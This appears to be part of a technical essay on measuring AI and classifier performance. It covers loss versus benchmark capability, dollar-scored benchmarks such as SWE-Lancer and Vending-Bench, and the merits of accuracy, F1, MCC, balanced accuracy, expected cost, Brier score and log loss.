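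In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much of models' progress their loss doesn't capture. Ivanov used release date and the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If the result carries over to the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The ratio hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of test data produced its curve.

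Developers could also raise a model's loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to something that does occur, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan warns that companies could get around a limit in subtler ways with almost no downside. The infinite loss correctly describes how well the model predicts a given text, but a regulator would be wrong to treat it as a measure of what the model can do.

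Broader measures of capability have not matched the steep fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of December 5 in which METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing additional output tokens before they answer. Loss does not measure this, because it scores one prediction at a time. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

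### Money: earnings as a score

Some benchmarks score a model by the money its work would have earned. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, uses 1,488 tasks from freelance software jobs on the marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In the coding tasks, a model is credited with the full price if its code passes tests written by professional engineers, and with nothing otherwise. In the management tasks, it has to pick the same freelancer proposal that the real manager picked.

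When OpenAI released the benchmark in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. On the public part of the benchmark, it solved 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks, earning about $208,000 out of $501,000. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but the scoring hasn't changed. The prices act as weights, so the $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 of the cheapest bug fixes. Unlike the equal weights of a typical leaderboard, these weights come from outside the benchmark, because clients agreed to pay those amounts.

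*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, also measures performance in dollars, but the dollars are simulated. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Its score is its net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, but finished its worst run with less than $500. If the developers had programmed the simulated customers to spend twice as much, every agent could have earned more without being any better at business. A score in dollars is easy to understand, but this one can't be checked against real earnings, as a real shop's profit can. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, it lost money.

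Even real prices do not measure the value of the work to society. Suppose that fixing a bug is worth $5,000 to a client, that a freelancer would do it for $200, and that they agree on $500. The fix creates $4,800 of value, and the price determines only how the two share it. A client could also pay $500 for software that floods a website with fake reviews, which makes other people worse off. Prices also depend on who can pay, much as patients' costs depended on access to care in Jacobs and Wallach's health example.

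AI also changes the prices these metrics rely on. The million dollars in *SWE-Lancer* is what clients paid people to do the work. If a model can do a $1,000 job for $2, other sellers will soon offer the same service and the price will fall, perhaps to a few dollars. The old price is then a reasonable estimate of what the client saves, but not of what the model's owner could earn.

Earnings also leave out the cost of failures. If an agent takes on 100 jobs at $500 each and does 40 of them properly, it earns $20,000. If clients have to spend $100 per job to tell the good work from the bad, checking costs them $10,000, half of what they paid the agent. An agent that declined the 60 jobs it couldn't do would get the same score and save clients most of that expense. A benchmark could subtract the cost of checking, but someone would have to estimate it.

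### The unit and the sample

All the jobs in *SWE-Lancer* concern the software of one company, Expensify. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and METR's tasks are mostly about software too. Reporting results in hours, bits or dollars makes them seem more general than they are. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also stresses that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can check. When METR's researchers graded agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

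*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons were converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Still, the gap is much larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human times, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than those errors.

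METR has begun to widen its sample. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

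Adding such tasks changes what the horizon means, because the result depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of well-specified two-hour tasks and 20% of vague ones. On a suite with equal numbers of both, it succeeds half the time, so its horizon is about two hours. In an office where nine out of ten two-hour tasks are vague, the same model would complete 26% of all two-hour tasks.

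## Deriving a metric from the value of outcomes or from required properties

*SWE-Lancer* credits a model with the price of every job it completes and counts a failed job as zero, although clients also lose something when a job fails. A metric can instead assign a value to every outcome, including each kind of mistake. If nobody knows those values, researchers can list the properties that any acceptable score should have and look for formulas that have them. Both approaches give a reason for choosing one formula over another, but they often lead to different formulas.

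### A factory with two classifiers

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, imagine a factory that makes electronic components. Half of them last a long time and go into cheap devices. The other half wear out sooner but deliver more power, so they go into expensive devices. The manager wants a classifier to sort them and has two candidates. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in a test, and what the factory gains or loses on average from one such component:

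| Component | Label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | Long-lived | 0.27 | 0.43 | 15 |
| Short-lived | Long-lived | 0.15 | 0.18 | −335 |
| Long-lived | Short-lived | 0.23 | 0.07 | −35 |
| Short-lived | Short-lived | 0.35 | 0.32 | 165 |

The loss of 335 is an average over everything that can follow when a short-lived component ends up in the wrong device, such as breakdowns, repairs and refunds.

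B has the higher accuracy (0.75 against 0.62) and the higher F1 (0.77 against 0.59), and also wins on precision and recall. The developers therefore recommend B. The manager doubts that these metrics are appropriate and tries both classifiers on parallel production lines. A turns out to gain 3.5 per component, and B to lose 3.5. Anyone with the table could have worked this out beforehand:

$$\text{A: } 0.27 \times 15 - 0.15 \times 335 - 0.23 \times 35 + 0.35 \times 165 = 3.5$$

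$$\text{B: } 0.43 \times 15 - 0.18 \times 335 - 0.07 \times 35 + 0.32 \times 165 = -3.5$$

Out of every 100 components, B labels 16 more long-lived ones correctly than A does, but 3 fewer short-lived ones. A correct label is worth 50 more than a wrong one if the component is long-lived (15 instead of −35), and 500 more if it is short-lived. B therefore gains 800 on the long-lived components and loses 1,500 on the short-lived ones.

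One common metric, specificity, does put A ahead. Specificity here is the share of short-lived components that get the right label, and it is 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B. But it isn't necessarily the right metric, even when mistakes about short-lived components are the worse kind. Dyrland and colleagues give a second set of gains for which those mistakes are still worse, yet B has the higher gain, 7.3 per component against 4.7. With these two classifiers, A is the better choice only if getting a short-lived component right matters more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times as much as getting a long-lived one right.

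The same numbers can describe a medical decision. Suppose the classes are two types of tumour that need different treatments, and that adding 335 to each gain gives a patient's remaining life in months. Patients then live seven months longer on average with A than with B, although B still scores better on most of the metrics.

### Value times frequency

The calculation works for any number of decisions and classes. Let U_ij be the value of making decision i when the true class is j, and let C_ij be the share of cases in which this happens. Each case contributes the value of its own outcome, so the average value per case is

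$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

The values U_ij form the utility matrix, and the confusion matrix supplies the shares. Adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of the systems. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, so averaging it makes sense. With two classes and two decisions, this leaves only two numbers to choose. When all systems are evaluated on the same test set, the number of cases in each class is also fixed, and the ranking depends on a single number, which for the factory is the ratio of 500 to 50.

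The possible decisions can differ from the classes. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the example of a doctor who looks at a brain scan and can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. The utility matrix has three rows, one for each decision, and two columns, one for each class. Accuracy and F1 can't score the decision to order more tests, because it is neither a correct nor an incorrect diagnosis.

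Ferrer uses costs instead of gains and divides the system's average cost by the lowest average cost possible when making the same decision for every input. A result above 1 means that people would do better without the system. For the hospital that judged a missed tumour to be as bad as 20 false alarms, the tumour program has an average cost of 0.24 per scan. Flagging no scans would give an average of 1.00 and flagging all of them 0.95, so the normalized cost is 0.24 / 0.95, or about 0.25.

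The factory does badly on this test. If the manager labelled every component short-lived, the average gain would be 0.5 × 165 − 0.5 × 35, or 65 per component. A's gain of 3.5 is better than B's loss, but the factory would earn far more without either classifier, provided it could sell that many expensive devices. In the medical version, giving everyone the treatment for the second type of tumour would raise average life expectancy by more than five years compared with using A. Accuracy does not show this, because a fixed label is right only half the time and both classifiers are more accurate than that.

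Ferrer's method also lets an evaluator replace the test set's share of each class with the share expected in use. Suppose a screening service finds one tumour in 1,000 scans, and the program still misses 20% of tumours and flags 4.2% of clear scans. Using the program would then cost about 46 per thousand scans, while flagging nothing would cost 20. Despite these advantages, Ferrer knows of only two tasks for which expected cost is the usual metric, verifying who is speaking and recognising which language they speak. NIST's regular evaluations of both tasks use it.

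The formula assumes that the value of one outcome doesn't depend on how often the others occur. Dyrland and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people would otherwise have to wait for all the results before they could value any of them. The assumption is usually reasonable, but not always. If radiologists have time to check only 60 flagged scans a day, a false alarm on a quiet day takes up a few minutes, but on a busy day it may delay a cancer patient's diagnosis. The hospital would then have to value each day's results as a whole.

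### Why F1, precision and MCC do not fit

For the hospital, finding one more tumour always makes up for 20 more false alarms. Every metric implies an exchange rate of this kind, which we can find by asking how many extra false alarms would cancel out the effect of one more found tumour. On the hospital's test of 50 tumours and 950 clear scans, the rates are:

| Metric | At a score of 0.2 | At a score of 0.5 | At a score of 0.8 |
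|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Precision | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Under F1, the value of finding a tumour falls as the program improves. A fixed utility matrix gives every tumour found the same value, so F1 must rank some pairs of programs wrongly, whatever the hospital's values are. For example, a program that finds 48 tumours with 150 false alarms has an F1 of 0.39, against 0.62 for the original program, even though it reduces the hospital's total loss from 240 to 190.

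Giving recall more weight doesn't solve the problem. F2 gives the original program a score of 0.71, at which finding one more tumour makes up for six more false alarms. To raise that six to 20, the hospital would have to replace the 2 in F2 with about 3.9, and a program with different results would need a different number. Ferrer also points out that if two systems make equally harmful mistakes, the one that flags more cases gets the higher score, whether or not the extra flags are correct.

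The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted and true labels when both are written as 0 or 1:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{n_{\text{positive}}\; n_{\text{negative}}\; n_{\text{flagged}}\; n_{\text{unflagged}}}}$$

TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The denominator contains the numbers of cases that are actually positive, actually negative, flagged and not flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1, random guessing scores 0 on average, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1. The tumour program scores 0.61.

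MCC can't be a sum of the values of individual outcomes. Suppose a test has 50 tumours and 50 clear scans. One program flags 20 scans, all of them tumours. Another flags 80, including all 50 tumours. Both have an MCC of 0.5. Now suppose the hospital tosses a coin for each scan to decide which program to use. On average this gives 35 true positives, 15 false positives, 15 false negatives and 35 true negatives, for an MCC of 0.4. But whatever the four outcomes are worth, the mixture's value lies halfway between the values of the two programs, so it can't be worse than both.

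Dyrland and colleagues conclude that such metrics make wrong comparisons in every classification problem. This means that they would rank some possible pair of classifiers in the wrong order, but the two programs a hospital is choosing between may not be such a pair. When the classes are balanced and both mistakes are equally bad, their plots show MCC agreeing almost perfectly with the true utility. Their reply, which is a good one for people who know the utilities, is that only those people can rely on this agreement, and they can use the utilities directly instead.

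### When the values are slightly wrong

A hospital's estimate that a missed tumour is as bad as 20 false alarms will never be exact. If small errors in such estimates often led people to choose the worse classifier, a conventional metric might be safer. Dyrland and colleagues tested whether they do by simulating a million pairs of classifiers.

For each pair of classifiers, they drew a true utility matrix at random, scaled so that the best outcome was worth 1 and the worst 0. They drew the share of each class uniformly between 0 and 1, and each classifier's success rate on each class from between 50% and 100%, with high rates more likely. Then they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the utilities and checked how often each method put the two classifiers in the wrong order. Accuracy misordered 8.7% of pairs, the fewest of the common metrics they tried, while the utilities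 with errors misordered about 4%. The utilities kept their advantage until the standard deviation of the errors reached somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25.

These percentages depend on the assumed distributions. Dyrland and colleagues acknowledge that a precise answer would require a survey of real classification problems, with their utilities and typical errors. Their choice to draw utilities independently of class shares probably matters a lot, because in medicine and fraud detection the rare class often matters most. Accuracy gives little weight to a rare class, so it would probably do worse on a realistic sample of such problems, and metrics that give rare classes more weight would do better.

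A low average error rate also doesn't protect every user. On the factory's scale, which runs from −335 to 165, an error of 0.1 amounts to 50 per component. If the manager put the gain from a correctly labelled long-lived component at 65 instead of 15, B would appear to earn 18 per component and A only 17.

The simulation also leaves out sampling error, which can be large when a few outcomes dominate the total. If the manager's trial had used 1,000 components on each line, the 13-point difference in accuracy would have had a standard error of about 2 points. The difference in gain, 7 per component, would have had a standard error of about 7.5, so B would have come out ahead by luck in roughly one trial in six. The manager would need about 4,500 components per line to reduce that standard error to half the difference in gain. A metric that reflects what people care about may need much more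 test data than accuracy does.

When people know the values of outcomes only roughly, Dyrland and colleagues recommend averaging the candidate utility matrices, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If the uncertainty is the same for both classes, the result is equivalent to accuracy. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly defines a metric as "decision-aligned" if it ranks predictions exactly as expected utility would under some assumed distribution of users' values.

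### Balanced accuracy

Dyrland and colleagues also reject balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. In this case their objection is too broad. On the hospital's test, balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{50} + \frac{TN}{950}\right)$$

In the hospital, balanced accuracy is a sum with fixed weights, in which a detected tumour counts as much as 19 correctly cleared scans. It therefore matches a utility matrix very close to the hospital's own, which has a ratio of 20. In the factory, where the classes are equally common, balanced accuracy is identical to accuracy, a metric that Dyrland and colleagues accept.

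Ferrer derives the general rule that balanced accuracy assigns each mistake a cost inversely proportional to how common the true class is. These costs are constant on any single test set, so balanced accuracy will never give a wrong ranking there to someone with the same costs.

The objection does hold when the test set changes. If 200 of the 1,000 scans showed tumours, finding a tumour would count as much as clearing only four scans, although missing one would harm the patient just as much. Balanced accuracy therefore fails Dyrland and colleagues' requirement that the utilities be independent of the class shares.

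The weights a metric implies can also be extreme. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, so its balanced accuracy is 99%. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate. Balanced accuracy then gives catching one fraud the same weight as leaving 999 honest customers alone, and a bank may well value them differently.

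### Starting from required properties

The organisers of a public competition usually don't know who will use the winning system or how much harm each kind of mistake will do. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) surveyed recent competitions and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for their metric. Organisers can justify a metric without knowing this harm by agreeing on properties that a good metric should have. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) proved which common metrics have which properties.

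Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever a wrong prediction becomes right and nothing else changes. This requirement is hard to dispute, and all the metrics in the table below satisfy it when there are two classes.

The constant baseline property requires random guessing to get the same average score no matter how many cases the guesser flags. F1 fails this test. Suppose half the cases are positive. Someone who flags 10% of them at random has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of about 0.17. Someone who flags 90% at random has the same precision but a recall of 0.9, for an F1 of about 0.64, which is higher than the tumour program's score. Both guessers average zero under MCC.

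The distance property requires that subtracting the score from its maximum gives a distance between two sets of labels. Distances obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This inequality is useful when the official labels are imperfect. If the program disagrees with the doctors on 50 scans, and the doctors are wrong on 20, the program is wrong on at most 70. This reasoning works for accuracy because accuracy depends only on the number of disagreements.

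| Metric | Monotonicity | Constant baseline | Distance | Matches a utility matrix on a fixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| MCC | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Gösgens and colleagues proved that a monotone metric for two classes can't have both a constant baseline and the distance property, so no metric in the table has all three properties.

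The proof is short. Take n scans of which one shows a tumour, and measure each program's distance from the truth. Let p be the distance if a program flags one clear scan and nothing else, q if it flags the tumour and one clear scan, and r if it flags two clear scans. A program that flags one scan at random has an average distance of (n − 1)p / n, and one that flags two has an average of (2q + (n − 2)r) / n. A constant baseline makes these equal:

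$$(n-1)\,p = 2q + (n-2)\,r$$

Two sets of labels that each flag one scan, but different scans, are at distance p from each other. A third set that flags both scans is at distance q from each, so the triangle inequality gives p ≤ 2q. Replacing 2q with p in the equation gives (n − 1)p ≥ p + (n − 2)r, and therefore p ≥ r. But if a program flags two clear scans, correcting one of those mistakes leaves it flagging a single clear scan. Monotonicity therefore requires r > p, which is a contradiction.

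Gösgens and colleagues keep monotonicity and suggest giving up distance in most cases. This leads to a family of metrics that includes MCC, which they call a natural choice for two classes. If someone needs a distance, they recommend the angle whose cosine is MCC. It ranks systems exactly as MCC does and approximately satisfies the constant baseline property.

The distance property seems less important when the aim is only to choose a system. Dividing true positives by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives gives the tumour program a score of 0.44. This score has the distance property and F1 doesn't, but both always rank systems in the same order. A hospital that switched from F1 to this score to get the distance property would therefore still choose the same program.

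The choice of metric can matter a lot in practice. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a rain forecasting model, which differed only in the predicted probability required to forecast rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed in 96.5% of comparisons. The researchers also suggest that metrics with more of the desired properties tend to agree with each other, but the rain data give this only mixed support. MCC disagreed with F1 in just 3.4% of comparisons, even though F1 lacks a constant baseline, one of the desired properties. It disagreed with balanced accuracy, which has a constant baseline, in 52%.

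### The disagreement over MCC

Gösgens and colleagues thus recommend a metric that Dyrland and colleagues reject. A different list of properties also rules it out. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, start from three axioms for rankings:

- Adding or removing a system must not change the order of the others.
- A system whose results are certain to be no better than another's must not rank above it.
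- Choosing at random between several systems must not produce a result better than the best of them or worse than the worst.

The coin toss between the cautious and the eager program shows that MCC violates the third axiom. F1, precision, recall and accuracy satisfy all three axioms, and balanced accuracy does so when the class shares are fixed. F1 passes this test even though no utility matrix matches it and it fails the constant baseline requirement. Yet another set of conditions singled out F1 from accuracy, precision and recall at the start. Each list of requirements is plausible on its own, so the choice of metric depends on which list one adopts.

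A constant baseline isn't desirable for the hospital. Flagging 10% of the scans at random would miss 45 tumours and cause 95 false alarms, for a total cost of 995. Flagging 90% at random would have a total cost of 955, which is slightly better because a missed tumour is so much worse than a false alarm. The total would be the same at every rate of random flagging only if a missed tumour were exactly as bad as 19 false alarms, the ratio of clear scans to tumours in the test. Balanced accuracy weights the two errors in this ratio, which is why it is the only metric in the table with both a constant baseline and a matching utility matrix.

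Gösgens and colleagues don't recommend balanced accuracy for general use, partly because it isn't symmetric. A symmetric score stays the same when the predicted and true labels are swapped, so missed tumours and false alarms affect it equally. If two programs correctly clear the same number of scans, one with 40 hits, 10 misses and 40 false alarms must get the same score as one with 40 hits, 40 misses and 10 false alarms, even though the first costs the hospital 240 and the second 810. The researchers accept that there are reasons to use an asymmetric metric in some applications, and medical screening is surely one of them.

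A constant baseline is more useful for interpreting a score than for choosing a system. A reader can't tell from an F1 of 0.64 whether a model beats guessing, but can tell from an MCC of 0.64 that it does. Ferrer's normalized cost reflects the user's costs and still has a similar reference point, since the best policy that ignores the input scores 1.

The strongest support for MCC has come from biomedical research. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that MCC is high only when a classifier does well on all four cells of the confusion matrix. They later proposed it as the standard metric for all two-class problems, in place of the area under the ROC curve, which summarises results over every possible threshold. Others have followed this advice, including *HoarePrompt* (2025), which uses language models to judge whether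 programs are correct and adopts MCC because missed bugs and false alarms both do harm. But that reason doesn't establish how much harm each does, and someone checking pacemaker software would probably accept many more false alarms than someone checking a game.

An MCC value is also harder to interpret than its supporters suggest. If the tumour program kept its success rates but half the scans showed tumours, its MCC would rise from 0.61 to 0.77. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated such changes together with errors in the official labels. Depending on the type of label error, the apparent MCC could be far too low or far too high, and a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high score. Other metrics had similar problems. Expert labels are often imperfect, and Foody cites disagreement between experts of up to 25%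 in some medical research.

### Letting the problem choose the properties

Hand and colleagues think much of this debate has the wrong starting point. They separate structural properties, such as monotonicity, a fixed range and a constant baseline, from properties that reflect what people want from the classification. The second group includes whether the metric accounts for costs, whether it treats the two classes alike, and whether it ignores one of the cells of the confusion matrix. They tabulate these properties for 26 metrics and stress that having a property is not necessarily good.

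The clearest example from Hand and colleagues is that F1 ignores true negatives, which they regard as a fault only where true negatives matter. Ignoring them makes sense for a search engine, which correctly leaves out millions of irrelevant pages for every query, because counting those pages would make almost any engine look excellent. In a medical test, however, each true negative may be a healthy person who avoids a biopsy. Other researchers have criticised F1 for ignoring true negatives in general. Hand and colleagues also warn that people often use a metric designed for one application in another, and F1, which comes from document search, is a common case.

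They also describe a metric that researchers designed for detecting card fraud. If investigating a flagged transaction costs θ, and missing a fraud costs k times as much, the total cost is

$$T = \theta\,(k \times FN + FP + TP)$$

The true positives count as a cost because the bank has to investigate them too. If an investigation costs $10 and a missed fraud costs $500, a detector that flags 80 transactions and misses 10 frauds costs $5,800. The formula multiplies the value of each outcome by its frequency and adds the results. It follows from how the bank works, and requiring symmetry or a constant baseline would not lead to it.

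Hand and colleagues praise Dyrland and colleagues' criticism of popular metrics, but note that the criticism assumes costs capture everything people care about. A scientist who wants to know whether two ways of labelling galaxies agree may have no costs in mind, and symmetry and distance are sensible requirements for that purpose. But costs are hard to avoid when choosing a system to act on, because every metric that ranks the systems implies some trade-off between the two kinds of mistake.

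The properties in the checklist help people rule out unsuitable metrics, but they usually need numbers to arrive at a single formula. In the checklist, F2 and related metrics count as able to take account of costs, but the rate at which they trade false positives against false negatives changes with the score, so they can't represent a fixed cost ratio. Two metrics can also have the same entries in the table and still rank systems differently.

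Competition organisers may not be able to get such numbers, and often want a compromise between two metrics instead. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, warn that averaging the two scores may not produce one. F1 is an average of precision and recall, yet it ranks some sets of systems exactly as one of the two alone would. They propose a score whose ranking differs from each metric's ranking by the same number of reordered pairs of systems. This defines a compromise clearly, but it depends on which systems take part, and it doesn't show that any user would want a score halfway between the two.

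### Undefined scores and unreachable ranges

One basic requirement for every metric, whatever its purpose, is that people can always compute it. If the tumour program flags nothing, its precision is zero divided by zero, and so is its MCC. MCC is defined only when both classes occur among the true labels and among the predictions (*The Dutch Draw*, 2022). *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) examines undefined values for many metrics. They matter most when evaluators compare small groups. If 5% of patients have a tumour, a group of 20 patients has a 36% chance of containing none, and the program's recall for that group is then undefined. Software may crash or silently report a recall of zero, which would look like a serious failure on that group.

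Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, summarise their studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest items such as articles, jobs or products. Researchers have used more than 30 such metrics, and proposed some of them without analysing their limitations. Several divide by zero for certain inputs. Many others have an unknown range, or a theoretical range whose ends no input can reach. For example, a metric meant to run from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair) might only produce values between 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 would then look middling, although it is two thirds of the way from the best achievable score to the worst.

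This can happen with ordinary formulas such as the Gini index, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Suppose a website has three job adverts and shows two of them to each of two users. At best, one advert appears twice and the others once, which gives a Gini index of 0.17. At worst, both users see the same two adverts, and the index is 0.33. Someone who expected a scale from 0 to 1 would think this worst outcome was fairly good.

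Rampisela and colleagues corrected several metrics by redefining the cases that caused a division by zero and rescaling the results, so that 0 and 1 mark the fairest and unfairest possible outcomes. They also found metrics that stay close to 0 however unfair the system is, and metrics so similar that reporting both adds nothing. From this they derived five questions for anyone who proposes a metric:

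1. Which inputs make the calculation impossible?
2. What is the range of the score, and how should people interpret it?
3. Which inputs produce the lowest and highest scores?
4. How sensitive is the score to changes in the input?
5. Does it lead to the same conclusions as an existing metric?

They call these five properties the bare minimum. A rescaled Gini index could do well on all five and still be a poor measure of fairness to jobseekers, because it counts only how often each advert appears. If a website showed every advert equally often but showed the well-paid jobs only to men, the index would still be 0, its best possible score.

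## Metrics for decisions whose costs are uncertain

A hospital that considers a missed tumour as bad as 20 false alarms can work out which program's errors do the least harm overall. A developer who sells one program to many hospitals can't, because one hospital may put the figure at 10 and another at 50. If the program gives each scan a probability of a tumour instead of a flag, each hospital can decide which scans to follow up. But the developer then needs a metric for judging the probabilities without knowing exactly how each hospital weighs the two kinds of error.

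### How costs set the threshold

A program's forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Of the scans to which it gives a 10% probability of a tumour, 10% should show one. Suppose a false alarm costs c and a missed tumour costs 1 − c. If a scan has probability p of showing a tumour, flagging it has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and clearing it has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. Flagging is at least as good when

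$$c(1-p) \le (1-c)\,p, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \ge c$$

The best decision threshold is therefore c. For the hospital, 1 − c is 20 times c, so c is 1/21, and the hospital should flag every scan with a forecast probability of at least 4.8%. This works only if the forecasts are calibrated. If the program reported half the true risk, a scan with a true risk of 8% would get a forecast of 4%, and the hospital would wrongly clear it.

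Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, take these two costs from a 1922 model of weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the storm comes, and failing to act before a storm costs L. If L is set to 1, c is the ratio C/L. A missed storm costs only 1 − c more than the right decision, because preparing for it would have cost c anyway. Regret is the average of these extra costs over all N cases:

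$$R(c) = c \times \frac{FP}{N} + (1-c) \times \frac{FN}{N}$$

With 40 false alarms and 10 missed tumours in 1,000 scans, the tumour program has a regret of about 0.011 at the hospital's value of c.

When c is 1/2, regret is half the share of wrong decisions, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Ranking programs by accuracy therefore weights the two errors equally. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case can be fatal and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. A c of 1/2 would mean that the harm of treatment is half as bad as death, and few patients would agree.

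### Averaging over every possible cost

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score can be derived from regret by assuming that all values of c between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Take a scan with a forecast of s. Hospitals with a c of at most s flag it, and the others clear it. If the scan shows a tumour, only the hospitals that clear it have any regret. If it doesn't, only those that flag it do. The average regret over all hospitals is

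$$\text{Tumour: } \int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2} \qquad \text{No tumour: } \int_0^s c\,dc = \frac{s^2}{2}$$

Both results are half the squared error. If a scan shows a tumour and the forecast was 20%, the squared error is 0.64 and the average regret is 0.32. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret. Flores and colleagues state the theorem without the factor of 2, although their proof of a more general version ends with it. The omission doesn't affect how the score ranks models.

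Log loss, which measures a language model's predictions in bits, comes from the same calculation with different weights. If each value of c has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals become

$$\text{Tumour: } \int_s^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln s \qquad \text{No tumour: } \int_0^s \frac{dc}{1-c} = -\ln(1-s)$$

These weights add up to infinity, so log loss is strictly a weighted total of regret and not an average.

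Log loss and the Brier score differ in how much weight they give to cases where one error is far worse than the other. Some hospitals may think a missed tumour is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and others 10 to 100 times. Log loss gives both ranges the same weight, while the Brier score gives the first about five times as much as the second. A hospital with a ratio of 20 might therefore prefer log loss. But log loss gives just as much weight to ratios between 100 and 1,000, and a single forecast of 0% for a tumour that is present makes the log loss infinite.

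The derivation gives both formulas a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that either distribution of costs resembles what hospitals believe. Finding that out would require asking them.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probabilities. If an event has a true probability of q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

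$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The second term is smallest when p equals q. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so even a perfect forecaster usually has a Brier score above zero.

Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that Brier scores from different groups of patients are hard to compare. If every patient has a 50% risk, a model that predicts each patient's risk correctly scores 0.25 on average. If the risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, such a model scores about 0.17. Half of the patients have the event in both groups, and the models are equally good, but the second group is easier to predict.

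Researchers often compare the score with that of a simple forecaster who gives everyone the average risk. If 20% of patients have the event, this forecaster scores 0.16, so a model that scores 0.10 removes 37.5% of the baseline's regret, averaged over all costs. This comparison helps readers see whether a model is useful, but the result also depends on how much risk varies between patients. If every patient had a true risk of 20%, even a perfect model would remove none of the baseline's regret.

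A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions for a particular user. In one of Hoessly's examples, an event has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100, and a forecast of 25% has a slightly worse one, 0.1125. If the event is a tumour, the hospital should flag the scan, because 10% is above its threshold of 4.8%. It would do so if it used the 25% forecast, but not if it used the 0% forecast.

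### The area under the ROC curve

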